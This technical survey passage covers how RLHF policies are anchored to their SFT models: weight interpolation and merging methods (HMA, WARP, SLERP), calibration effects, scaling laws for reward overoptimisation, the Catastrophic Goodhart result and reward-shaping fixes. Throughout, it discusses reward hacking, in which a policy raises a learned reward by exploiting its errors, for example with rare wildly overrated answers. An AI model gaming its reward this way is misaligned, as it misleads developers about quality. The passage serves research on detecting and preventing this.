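|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Uses an earlier checkpoint | After 2, 4, 6 or 8 rounds |
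| L1 penalty | Charges for the size of each weight's change | 0.04 to 1 |
| L2 penalty | Charges for the square of each change | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Distillation | Charges for differences between the two models' outputs | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-1}$ |
| LoRA | Trains small added matrices instead of all weights | Ranks 16 to 512 |
| Replay | Mixes in pretraining text | 0.25 to 4 times the RLHF data |
| KL penalty, with PPO | Charges for divergence from the SFT model | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |

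For each method, they plotted benchmark score against reward. Every method that reduced forgetting also reduced the reward, but interpolation gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. Replay did better than interpolation on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. Even the largest replay set, 1.6 billion tokens, was only about 0.13% of the pretraining text, so it may have contained too few examples of some abilities.

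With PPO, interpolation also preserved much more reading comprehension at a given reward than the KL penalties did. But PPO was hard to train in this set-up. With a KL coefficient below 0.05, the model collapsed before reaching its best reward, and Lin and colleagues took the best of three seeds.

Two features of the comparison favour interpolation. Researchers can evaluate as many points as they like on the interpolation curve from one training run, whereas each new penalty strength needs its own run. The horizontal axis is also a reward model's score, so the curves cannot show whether people would judge a mixture better or worse.

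Lin and colleagues recommend a ratio of 0.2, which they found to reduce the alignment tax without hurting the reward. The paper's formula uses this ratio as the trained policy's weight, but the plotted rewards for ratios of 0.2 to 0.4 are all close to the trained policy's reward, so 0.2 is probably the SFT model's weight, which would make $\eta=0.8$.

### Different ratios for different layers

Lin and colleagues then divided the 26 layers into input, middle and output parts, and mixed one part at a time. Mixing only the input layers raised both the reward and the reading score above the policy's. They explain this with a simplified classifier whose features each fail with some probability. Two models that rely on different features are less likely to fail together, so their average is more robust, provided both tasks can use the same features. The early layers of a language model represent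 basic properties of words, which are useful for both reading comprehension and conversation.

Their heterogeneous model averaging (HMA) gives each part its own ratio:

1. Train the policy as usual.
2. Let it answer the training prompts, and sample about 2,000 answers from the 5,000 with the highest rewards.
3. Divide the layers into $K$ parts, by default three, and choose an average SFT share $w$.
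4. Give each part $i$ an adjustable number $s_i$ and set its SFT share to

$$w_i=Kw\,\frac{\sigma(s_i)+\epsilon}{\sum_j\big(\sigma(s_j)+\epsilon\big)}$$

5. Adjust the $s_i$ by gradient descent so that the merged model gives the sampled answers the highest probability.

The constant $\epsilon$ keeps the shares from spreading too far apart. With $w=0.2$, $K=3$ and $\epsilon=1$, each share stays between 0.12 and 0.30. (The printed formula omits the factor $K$, so its shares would add up to $w$ instead of averaging $w$.)

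Fixing the average is meant to hold forgetting roughly constant while the search recovers reward. HMA needs no examples of the abilities it protects, whereas AdaMerging, an earlier method, fits a ratio to each layer with data from a chosen task. When Lin and colleagues ran AdaMerging on reading comprehension data, the model did poorly on common sense. HMA did better than a single ratio with all three training algorithms. Its advantage shrank when the model was divided into six or nine parts, probably because the ratios overfitted the reward.

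Lin and colleagues also tested HMA on two larger public models trained with DPO, one built on Mistral-7B and one on Gemma-7B. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with its own on AlpacaEval 2.

| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β (Mistral) | Zephyr-7B-β with HMA | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Zephyr-7B-Gemma with HMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 8.10% | 9.32% | 11.3% | 11.5% |
| Reading | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
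| Common sense | 66.34 | 66.55 | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| Translation | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

HMA raises every score for both models, but the gains are small. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 9% has a standard error of about one point. GPT-4 did not judge the SFT models or a mixture with a single ratio, but a smaller open preference model ranked HMA above the single-ratio mixture for the Mistral model.

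### Combining several trained policies

WARP, whose first stage is a moving-average reference during training, ends with two merging stages. Ramé and colleagues train $M$ policies from the same starting weights $\theta_{\text{init}}$ and vary only the order of the prompts. They then merge the policies by spherical linear interpolation (SLERP). For two policies whose weight changes are $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, with an angle $\Omega$ between them, the result is

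$$\theta_{\text{slerp}}=\theta_{\text{init}}+\frac{\sin[(1-\lambda)\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_1+\frac{\sin[\lambda\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_2$$

The last stage interpolates towards the start, just as in the basic procedure:

$$\theta_\eta=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{init}}+\eta\,\theta_{\text{slerp}}$$

Suppose a model has two weights, and two policies differ from the starting weights by $\delta_1=(2,0)$ and $\delta_2=(0,2)$. These changes are at right angles, as they nearly are in real models. Their ordinary average is (1, 1), which has length 1.41, so the merged policy has moved less far from the start than either original policy. SLERP at $\lambda=0.5$ multiplies each change by $\sin45^\circ=0.71$ and adds the results, giving (1.41, 1.41), which has the original length of 2. Interpolating towards the start at $\eta=0.3$ then multiplies this change by 0.3, giving (0.42, 0.42).

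Preserving the length matters if each run's weight change has a small part shared with the other run and a larger part of its own. An ordinary average leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the rest. SLERP keeps the run-specific part at its original length and multiplies the shared part by about 1.41, so the merged policy moves further than either parent in the direction that training favored in both runs. In the Gemma experiments, SLERP gave higher rewards than either parent or ordinary averaging, at a slightly higher KL.

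Interpolating towards the starting weights gave more reward at a given KL than any point along the two training runs. Longer training helped even at low KL, as long as a smaller $\eta$ was used afterwards, and merging five policies worked better than merging two. Ramé and colleagues also repeated the procedure, using the mixture at $\eta=0.3$ as the next starting point. Human-style side-by-side ratings run from −1.5 ("much worse") to 1.5 ("much better"), with zero for a tie.

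| Policy | Total RL steps | Score against Mistral 7B v2 | Score against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, moving-average reference | 9,000 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, 1 iteration | 18,000 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, 2 iterations | 32,000 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, 3 iterations | 46,000 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, 5 iterations | 66,000 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The first iteration doubles the number of steps and brings the largest gain. The best policy takes five times as many steps as a single run, though the two runs in each iteration can happen in parallel. The comparison includes no policy trained in one run of 18,000 or 46,000 steps, so some of the improvement may come from extra training.

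After three iterations of WARP, the policy scored 66.8% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 57.6% on MMLU. Google's Gemma 7B 1.1 release scored 55.6% and 56.4%. Because that release was trained separately and is not the SFT model that WARP started from, the comparison measures overall quality, not the alignment tax.

### Calibration and accuracy above both parents

Preference training can also damage a model's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Hu and colleagues found that this error was much larger in instruction-tuned models than in their base models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the mean confidence of Gemma 3 models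 rose from around 40% to over 90%, with no matching gain in accuracy.

They mixed each instruction-tuned model with its base model, mainly by SLERP. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 12B. A higher ToxiGen score means the model is better at avoiding toxic content.

| Instruction-tuned share | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | IFEval | Hard mathematics | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
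| 0 (base model) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.22 | 40.7% | 38.8% | 43.3 |
| 0.8 | 42.1% | 0.40 | 67.1% | 52.9% | 58.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

At a share of 0.4, the mixture is more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either of the two models it combines and has less than half the instruction-tuned model's calibration error. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and with other merging methods.

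The geometric average may explain how a mixture can be more accurate than either of the models it combines. Suppose a question has three options, A, B and C, and A is correct. One model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 and picks B. The other gives 0.35, 0.05 and 0.60 and picks C. Their geometric average, rescaled to sum to 1, is 0.45, 0.18 and 0.36, so the mixture picks A, with less confidence than the second model had in its wrong answer. This works when the models make different mistakes. Temperature scaling, the standard correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant, so it can lower confidence but cannot change which answer comes first.

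Hu and colleagues report improvements of more than four points for the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, but they measure these from the instruction-tuned model. The gain over both parents is smaller. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the best mixture is 4.4 points above the instruction-tuned model and 1.9 above the base model.

It also loses nearly half of the instruction-following score. These mixtures move the weights towards the base model, so they undo supervised fine-tuning along with preference training. Mixing with the SFT model might recover calibration with a smaller loss in instruction following, but Hu and colleagues did not test this.

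Mixing in just 10% of the base model lowers the ToxiGen safety score by 28 points, while instruction following and mathematics barely change. With any form of interpolation, safety can change abruptly even when scores on other benchmarks change smoothly. Hu and colleagues reply that no mixture is less safe than the base model, which is already public. However, in their results for Qwen2.5-7B, every mixture scored below the base model on ToxiGen, though by at most 2.5 points. For developers, the relevant comparison is with the policy they would otherwise deploy.

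### Merging before reinforcement learning

Merging can also prepare a model for RLHF. In *Balanced Actor Initialization*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) used PPO to train a model that had learned to reason from a stronger model's long solutions. Its answers became drastically shorter within the first few steps and never regained their length. The reward also fell sharply but then recovered.

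Their remedy has two stages. They average the reasoning model equally with an ordinary instruction-following SFT model, then mix the result with the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{base}}+(1-\alpha)\Big(\tfrac12\,\theta_{\text{instruct}}+\tfrac12\,\theta_{\text{reason}}\Big)$$

Every ratio they tried reduced or removed the collapse in length. At $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.6, answers grew steadily longer during training. But benchmark scores were higher with much less of the base model. The Arena-Hard score was 35.9 at $\alpha=0.1$, 25.2 at 0.5 and 11.5 at 0.9.

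Averaged over nine benchmarks, the best merged starting model scored 55.2 after RLHF, while the reasoning model scored 53.6 before RLHF and 51.5 after it. Arena-Hard accounts for 2.2 of the 3.7 points between the two RLHF runs. Zheng and colleagues report no run without base weights ($\alpha=0$), so the scores do not show whether the 10% of base weights helped or whether averaging the two SFT models was enough. The evidence on stability is clearer, because for the reward curves they mixed only the reasoning model and the base model, in equal shares. The early drop in reward largely disappeared.

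When training starts from a merged model, the effect of a KL penalty depends on the reference model. If the reference is a copy of the merged model, the penalty protects the abilities that survived the merge. If the reference is still the reasoning model, the penalty pulls the policy back towards the weights that caused the collapse.

### Why the results differ

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) found almost none of these benefits in their vision-language study, *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one by supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning and one by reinforcement learning. The best mixture of the two models' weights gave the supervised version a share of 0.25.

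| Model | MathVision | MathVerse | MathVista | MMMU | MMStar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.1 | 42.3 | 66.4 | 53.5 | 63.2 | 50.3 |
| Supervised | 29.7 | 47.2 | 65.6 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 51.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 29.0 | 52.1 | 72.6 | 55.1 | 66.5 | 55.1 |
| Mixture | 29.6 | 50.4 | 71.8 | 53.7 | 66.2 | 54.3 |

Weighting the two parents' averages by their shares gives 54.2, almost exactly the mixture's score. TIES merging did worse than simple averaging, and Chen and colleagues describe the two models as incompatible under TIES.

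The choice of endpoints explains much of the contrast with OpenLLaMA. Lin and colleagues mixed a policy with the model it was trained from, so moving back towards that model undid part of a single change. Chen and colleagues mixed two models that had been trained in different ways from the same starting model, and moving towards one meant losing what the other had learned. The supervised model's answers were also more than ten times as long as the other model's, and on MathVision it used the word "wait" 249,091 times while the other model never used it. If a mixture reasons at length on some questions and answers briefly on others, its accuracy will tend to be a weighted average of the two models' accuracies.

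How a model was trained also affects how well it merges. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained separate Llama 3.1 8B models for mathematics, coding, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by GRPO. They merged the models in pairs and measured how much of its original score each one lost.

| Merging method | Average loss, supervised models | Average loss, GRPO models |
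|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 22% | 17% |
| Task arithmetic (adding the weight changes) | 18% | 8.3% |
| TIES | 19% | 7.1% |
| DARE with TIES | 19% | 7.1% |

The advantage also appeared with PPO and REINFORCE++, and with Llama 3.2 3B and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3. Plain averaging halves each weight change, which may be why it reduced even the GRPO models' puzzle score by 56%.

Ren and colleagues attribute the difference partly to training on the model's own answers, which requires smaller changes. For mathematics, the weight change had a length of 6.5 after supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, 2.36 after fine-tuning on the model's own best answers and 0.78 after reinforcement learning. They add that policy-gradient updates shrink as rewards become more uniform and that learning from bad answers as well as good ones makes the updates less biased.

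The direction of a weight change matters as well as its size. Moving a supervised model towards its merging partner damaged it, while a random change of the same length did little harm. But the test does not show that GRPO models are inherently more robust, because the changes made to them were also smaller.

All five tasks had answers that a program could check, and none of the pairs consisted of an SFT model and the policy trained from it. Still, the measurements suggest that such a pair should usually be easy to interpolate after online reinforcement learning, because the two models are close together, though interpolation would also have less forgetting to reverse. The measurements also help explain the severe forgetting on OpenLLaMA. The main algorithm there was rejection sampling fine-tuning, which belongs to the type that moved the weights three times as far as GRPO did.

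A developer can check for these problems with little compute by testing the midpoint first. If the model at $\eta=0.5$ scores well below the average of the two models being interpolated on a benchmark, the straight line between their weights crosses a region of poor performance, and an earlier checkpoint or a stronger penalty during training is a better choice. If it scores close to that average on every test, interpolation only trades one ability for another. Scores clearly above the average justify a finer search over $\eta$.

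## Telling when the anchor is failing

Interpolation can repair a damaged policy only if the developer notices the damage. The training reward usually keeps rising despite the damage, so the developer needs other measurements from the same checkpoints.

### What to log

| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Reward | The reward model's raw score on a fixed set of prompts: the average and the highest values |
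| KL from the original SFT model | The average log-ratio of whole answers, even if training uses another reference |
| KL between successive policies | The same calculation against the previous checkpoint |
| Length | The average number of tokens, and the share of answers that hit the limit |
| Entropy | The average spread of the policy's next-token probabilities |
| Held-out quality | Comparisons with the SFT model's answers, by people or a judge that did not supply the reward |
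| Abilities | A separate benchmark for each ability that matters |

An anchor is too weak if reward and KL rise while held-out quality falls. It may be too strong if KL stays near zero and both reward and quality stay close to the SFT model's, although a low learning rate can produce the same pattern. If quality rises but one ability falls, the anchor is probably constraining the wrong thing, because a KL penalty measures change only on the training prompts.

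### The overoptimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how true quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then used PPO, without a KL penalty, to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy to maximize a smaller model's score.

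The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, this curve fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The slope is $a-b-b\log d$, so the peak lies at $d^*=e^{a/b-1}$ and has height $b\,d^*$. Take $a=0.6$ and $b=0.2$, values chosen only for illustration. The peak is then at $d^*=e^2\approx7.4$, a KL of 55, with a gain of 1.48. At a KL of 403 the whole gain is gone. The proportions are the same for any $a$ and $b$:

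| KL, as a multiple of the KL at the peak | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the peak gain | 85% | 95% | 100% | 92% | 61% | 0% |

Stopping at half the best KL costs little, while going to four times the best KL loses more than a third of the gain.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and nearly the same $a$. The KL at the peak depends exponentially on $a/b$, so lowering $b$ from 0.2 to 0.15 in the example would raise it from 55 to 403 and double the gain. A KL target that suits one reward model can therefore be badly wrong for another.

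Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between the two reward models' scores was nearly the same. Results from only two sizes are weak evidence about much larger policies.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. The gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached, whatever the coefficient, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. It raised the training reward at a given KL, with no measurable gain in gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. Later experiments with reference resets and gradient regularisation reached a higher true reward than any fixed penalty tried, so the choice of anchor can change the reward curve as well as the stopping point.

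KL values are comparable only within one training method. Sampling 1,000 answers and keeping the best gives a KL of 5.9 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), while reinforcement learning produces a much higher KL for the same improvement.

### Later versions of the curve

The same formula fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting the loss for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, relied more on length. Answers that get longer during training can therefore be a warning sign even while KL is low.

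The 2022 experiments found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies one, in which the gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. The reasoning treats the qualities of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A KL of $K$ can then raise average quality by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, so they cannot support a gain much above that of the best of $2M$ draws, about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$. Past the point where the two limits meet, extra KL brings more risk but no further gain.

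The rule fitted well ($R^2$ of 97% to 99%) in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It implies that the KL budget should grow by only about 2.3 nats when there is ten times as much data. These experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers, which uses KL efficiently. For PPO, the rule suggests how the budget should grow with more data, but not how large it should be.

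### When a small KL is no protection

Both limits above assume that extreme scores are very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the rewards of the SFT model's answers instead have a heavy tail, then for any target reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy exceeds the target within the budget. A tail is heavy if the share of answers scoring above $t$, written $\bar F(t)$, shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-\lambda t}$.

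The proof builds such a policy. It raises the total probability of all answers scoring above $t$ to $c/t$ and scales the others down slightly. The average reward rises by roughly $c$ or more, and the KL is about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

Suppose $c=1$ and $t=1{,}000$. With the heavy tail $\bar F(t)=t^{-3}$, the KL is about 0.014, and it falls to 0.00003 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. With $\bar F(t)=e^{-t}$, the KL is 0.99 and stays near 1 however large $t$ becomes. With the heavy tail, the policy can behave like the SFT model 999 times in 1,000 and give a wildly overrated answer once, which raises the reward without improving the average quality of the answers.

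The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely grow together under an ordinary penalty. They are more concerned about controllers that hold KL at a fixed target, because training could then make the rare bad answers more extreme by giving up quality elsewhere.

They also prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the reward model's error is independent of true quality, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit. But independence rarely holds. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model makes errors, with a standard deviation of 2, only on answers whose quality is within one point of the average. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest-scoring answers are mediocre ones with large errors. Selecting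 ever higher scores therefore brings average quality back to where it started. This kind of dependence could explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even if their reward models had light tails.

Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed rewards in two open reward models. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL of 13.35, so a KL penalty would easily have prevented this. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and other reward models may behave differently.

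Average KL and average reward can both look normal during a failure, so developers should also record the highest rewards and read the answers that earned them. Bounding the reward removes the problem but can hide important differences between outcomes. For example, an agent that trades shares would stop distinguishing large losses from ruinous ones if its reward had a floor.

### Limiting damage or repairing the reward

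Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call KL regularisation a "last-resort hedge". It limits the damage from a faulty reward but doesn't correct the reward, and it also rules out good policies far from the supervised fine-tuned model.

A result in the same paper helps the case for keeping the penalty. Let $h$ be the size of the reward model's error on an answer. For any $\lambda>0$,

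$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[h]\le\frac1\lambda\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{sft}})+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{sft}}}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big)$$

The last term depends only on the SFT model, so KL is the only part of the bound that changes during training. If the SFT model's errors have mean $m$, spread $s$ and roughly normal tails, the best choice of $\lambda$ gives a bound of $m+s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. With $m$ and $s$ both 0.5, the average error is at most 1.5 at a KL of 2 and 2.5 at a KL of 8. KL is worth logging even when it isn't penalised, because it is much easier to measure than the error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the last term is infinite for every $\lambda$ and the inequality gives no finite bound, which is consistent with the theorem of Kwa and colleagues.

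Wang and colleagues instead propose adjusting the reward to allow for errors in it. They assume that the scores for a prompt may be wrong by a total of $\delta$, and choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy under the same altered scores. For the three answers with scores 0, 1 and 3, $\delta=4$ gives C 75% of the probability, B 25% and A 0%. In training, they implement this as a bonus added to the scores of sampled answers, and they increase $\delta$ as the KL from the SFT model grows.

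The experiments used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, a second reward model as judge, and five seeds. With the method, the judge's score rose by 1.43 at its peak, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. Standard robust optimisation, which guards against the worst absolute reward instead of the worst regret, reached only 0.79. The training losses contained no KL penalty, so the comparison does not show whether a well-chosen penalty would have done as well. As $\delta$ grows, the theoretical solution approaches equal probability for all answers rather than the SFT model's distribution, so the method does not protect the SFT model's abilities.

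### Correcting the reward model for drift

A reward model is trained on the SFT model's answers but has to score the policy's answers. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training on more of the SFT model's answers does not solve this mismatch. If the reward model is too simple to match human preferences everywhere, the version that best matches them on the SFT model's answers differs from the version that best matches them on the policy's.

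Their remedy retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, without new labels, and multiplies each pair's loss by

$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y_w\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{sft}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

If the policy gives one answer twice as often as the SFT model and the other three times as often, the pair gets six times the weight. The researchers retrain the reward model after every 100,000 samples and make the current policy the new KL reference, since the reward model should now be accurate near that policy. The table gives win rates in per cent against human-written summaries, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model as labeller and judge.

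| Model | SFT | DPO | Ordinary PPO or GRPO | Corrected, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 79.8 |

Only the Pythia 1B row averages several seeds. The gains over PPO were about three points on general chat prompts. The win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4% with GPT-4.1 Nano as labeller and judge.

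The weights may contribute less than these results suggest. Because weights on whole answers are very noisy, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 1,000 into 1.007. In a single-seed ablation, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Using the new KL references with the old reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Most of the improvement therefore came from moving the reference. Lowering $\beta$ with a fixed reference also helped, but less than the full method.

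### Bounding the reward

The reward itself can also level off before it becomes unreliable. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare each answer with a reference answer from the starting model and train on

$$r_{\text{PAR}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

This reward is called Preference As Reward (PAR) because it equals the Bradley–Terry probability that the new answer would beat the reference answer. It rises from 0.50 for a tie to 0.982 for a lead of four points and 0.998 for six. Going from four to six points adds only 0.016, so there is little incentive to push scores to extremes during training. By default, PAR averages over ten reference answers, but using one worked about as well.

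Gemma2-2B was trained with PPO for one epoch on UltraFeedback, and DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers. Win rates are measured against the SFT model and corrected for length.

| Reward | Win rate at the end | Length at the end | MT-Bench at the end | Win rate, best checkpoint | MT-Bench, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 | 70.5% | 4.94 |
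| Clipped to a running range | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 | 70.6% | 4.92 |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 | 70.0% | 4.83 |
| Scaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 | 69.0% | 4.81 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 | 69.4% | 4.93 |

A policy trained on the raw score went from good to useless within a single epoch. PAR lengthened the period in which training could safely be stopped, and its performance held up through a second epoch, when the two next-best methods declined. Fu and colleagues say that PAR did not produce a better policy than the raw score's best checkpoint. Clipping scores to a running range failed, perhaps because the range moves up with the policy's scores.

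Some of PAR's effect may come from a stronger anchor. The slope of $\sigma$ is never more than a quarter, so with the same KL coefficient $\beta$ the penalty is at least four times as strong relative to the reward. Raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 also raised the win rate of ordinary PPO. A developer who adopts PAR should therefore tune $\beta$ again. GRPO showed no reward hacking in this set-up, even with the raw score, so the collapse also depended on the training algorithm. Fu and colleagues suspect that it was caused by the critic, whose loss was much less stable with unbounded rewards.

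### Replacing the reference with entropy

Removing the reference model would save memory, and SimPO, an offline method similar to DPO, works well without one. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show that SimPO's loss follows from maximising reward plus entropy, apart from a length correction and a fixed margin. They then tried the same objective online, with the reward

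$$r(x,y)-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where training with a KL penalty worked, the entropy version overoptimised at every model size. At $10^{-7}$, the models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters trained stably, but the 1-billion-parameter model did about as well with no entropy term at all. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its SFT model at any entropy coefficient, even at half that learning rate.

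An entropy bonus is a KL penalty with random text as the reference, because entropy equals a constant minus the KL from the distribution that gives every sequence the same probability. If we ignore the length correction, the best policy under this bonus gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, regardless of how plausible the SFT model finds it. If the reward model gives nonsense a middling score, each of the countless nonsensical answers is as likely as a sensible answer with that score.

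Entropy and KL in the training logs were useful warning signs. Entropy rose in the runs that overoptimised and fell in the stable ones. The KL between successive policies kept growing in runs trained with the entropy term, even in some that looked healthy early on. Very tight PPO clipping did not prevent this growth in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. When Çağatan and Akgün reversed the sign of the entropy term, they prevented overoptimisation at 1 billion parameters but got no stable improvement at 2.8 billion. They ran each configuration with one seed, so the difference between sizes may be due to chance.

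### Training without a KL term

Some large training runs have no KL term. Wang and colleagues cite two from 2025: Open-Reasoner-Zero, which scaled up PPO with rule-based rewards, and DAPO, which removed the KL term from GRPO for long chains of reasoning. DAPO's developers argue that training need not suppress a large divergence from the initial model if reasoning improves.

The argument holds when a program checks the final answer. A correct checker is as accurate on the policy's answers as on the SFT model's, so its error does not grow as the policy moves away from the SFT model. Learning to reason at length also requires a large change in the output, which a KL penalty would discourage.

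A learned reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the supervised fine-tuned model, so the success of mathematics runs without a penalty is little evidence that the penalty is unnecessary for human preferences. Even when a checker provides the reward, dropping the penalty isn't always safe. A prompt can contain a loophole, as in the experiments on trusted-direction projection, and a mathematics checker doesn't detect whether the model has forgotten how to translate. The phone-app agents described earlier collapsed without a KL penalty even though a program checked their actions.

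Papers from 2026 differ in how they use KL with learned rewards. Asghari and colleagues use a moving-average reference, while Wang and colleagues apply no KL penalty and use KL only to set the size of their hedge. A developer who drops the KL penalty for a learned reward should at least keep the SFT model to measure KL against, save checkpoints often and choose among them by held-out quality.

### Symptoms and changes

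| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and KL rise, held-out quality falls | Anchor too weak for this reward model | Collect new comparisons of the policy's answers and check the reward model's accuracy on them | Return to the best checkpoint, then raise $\beta$ or retrain the reward model on the new pairs |
| KL near zero, reward and quality flat | Anchor too strong, or learning rate too low | Run short trials that change $\beta$ and the learning rate separately | Keep the change that improves held-out quality |
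| Quality rises, one ability falls | Training prompts do not use that ability | Measure KL on prompts that do | Add supervised examples of it, or interpolate towards the SFT model |
| Penalty stays small, KL from the SFT model keeps growing | The reference is moving with the policy | Plot the KL from both models | Limit the number of resets, or keep part of the penalty on the SFT model |
| Answers lengthen, and their lead vanishes at equal length | Reward model favours length | Compare answers of similar length | Correct the reward model's training data |
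| Average KL is small, but a few rewards are extreme | Heavy-tailed reward error | Read the highest-scoring answers and recompute the average without them | Bound the reward and search for $\beta$ again |
| Entropy and the KL between successive policies both rise | Nothing pulls the policy back to the SFT model, or the learning rate is too high | Repeat from an earlier checkpoint without any entropy bonus, then with a lower learning rate | Restore the KL penalty or keep the lower rate |
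| Entropy falls towards zero | Policy repeats one high-scoring pattern | Sample several answers to each prompt | Use an earlier checkpoint and a larger $\beta$ |
| Changing $\beta$ has no effect on KL | Faulty penalty, such as $k_1$ in the loss | Start from a policy that has drifted and train with the reward set to zero: KL should fall | Put $k_1$ in the reward |
| KL is large, but quality and every ability hold up | Possibly no failure | Add new prompts and a second judge | Leave $\beta$ alone and keep measuring |

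## Comparing methods across model sizes and families

A developer can tell from a training log whether one run's anchor is working, but has to compare several runs to choose between anchors. Most published comparisons change other things along with the anchor.

### A fair comparison

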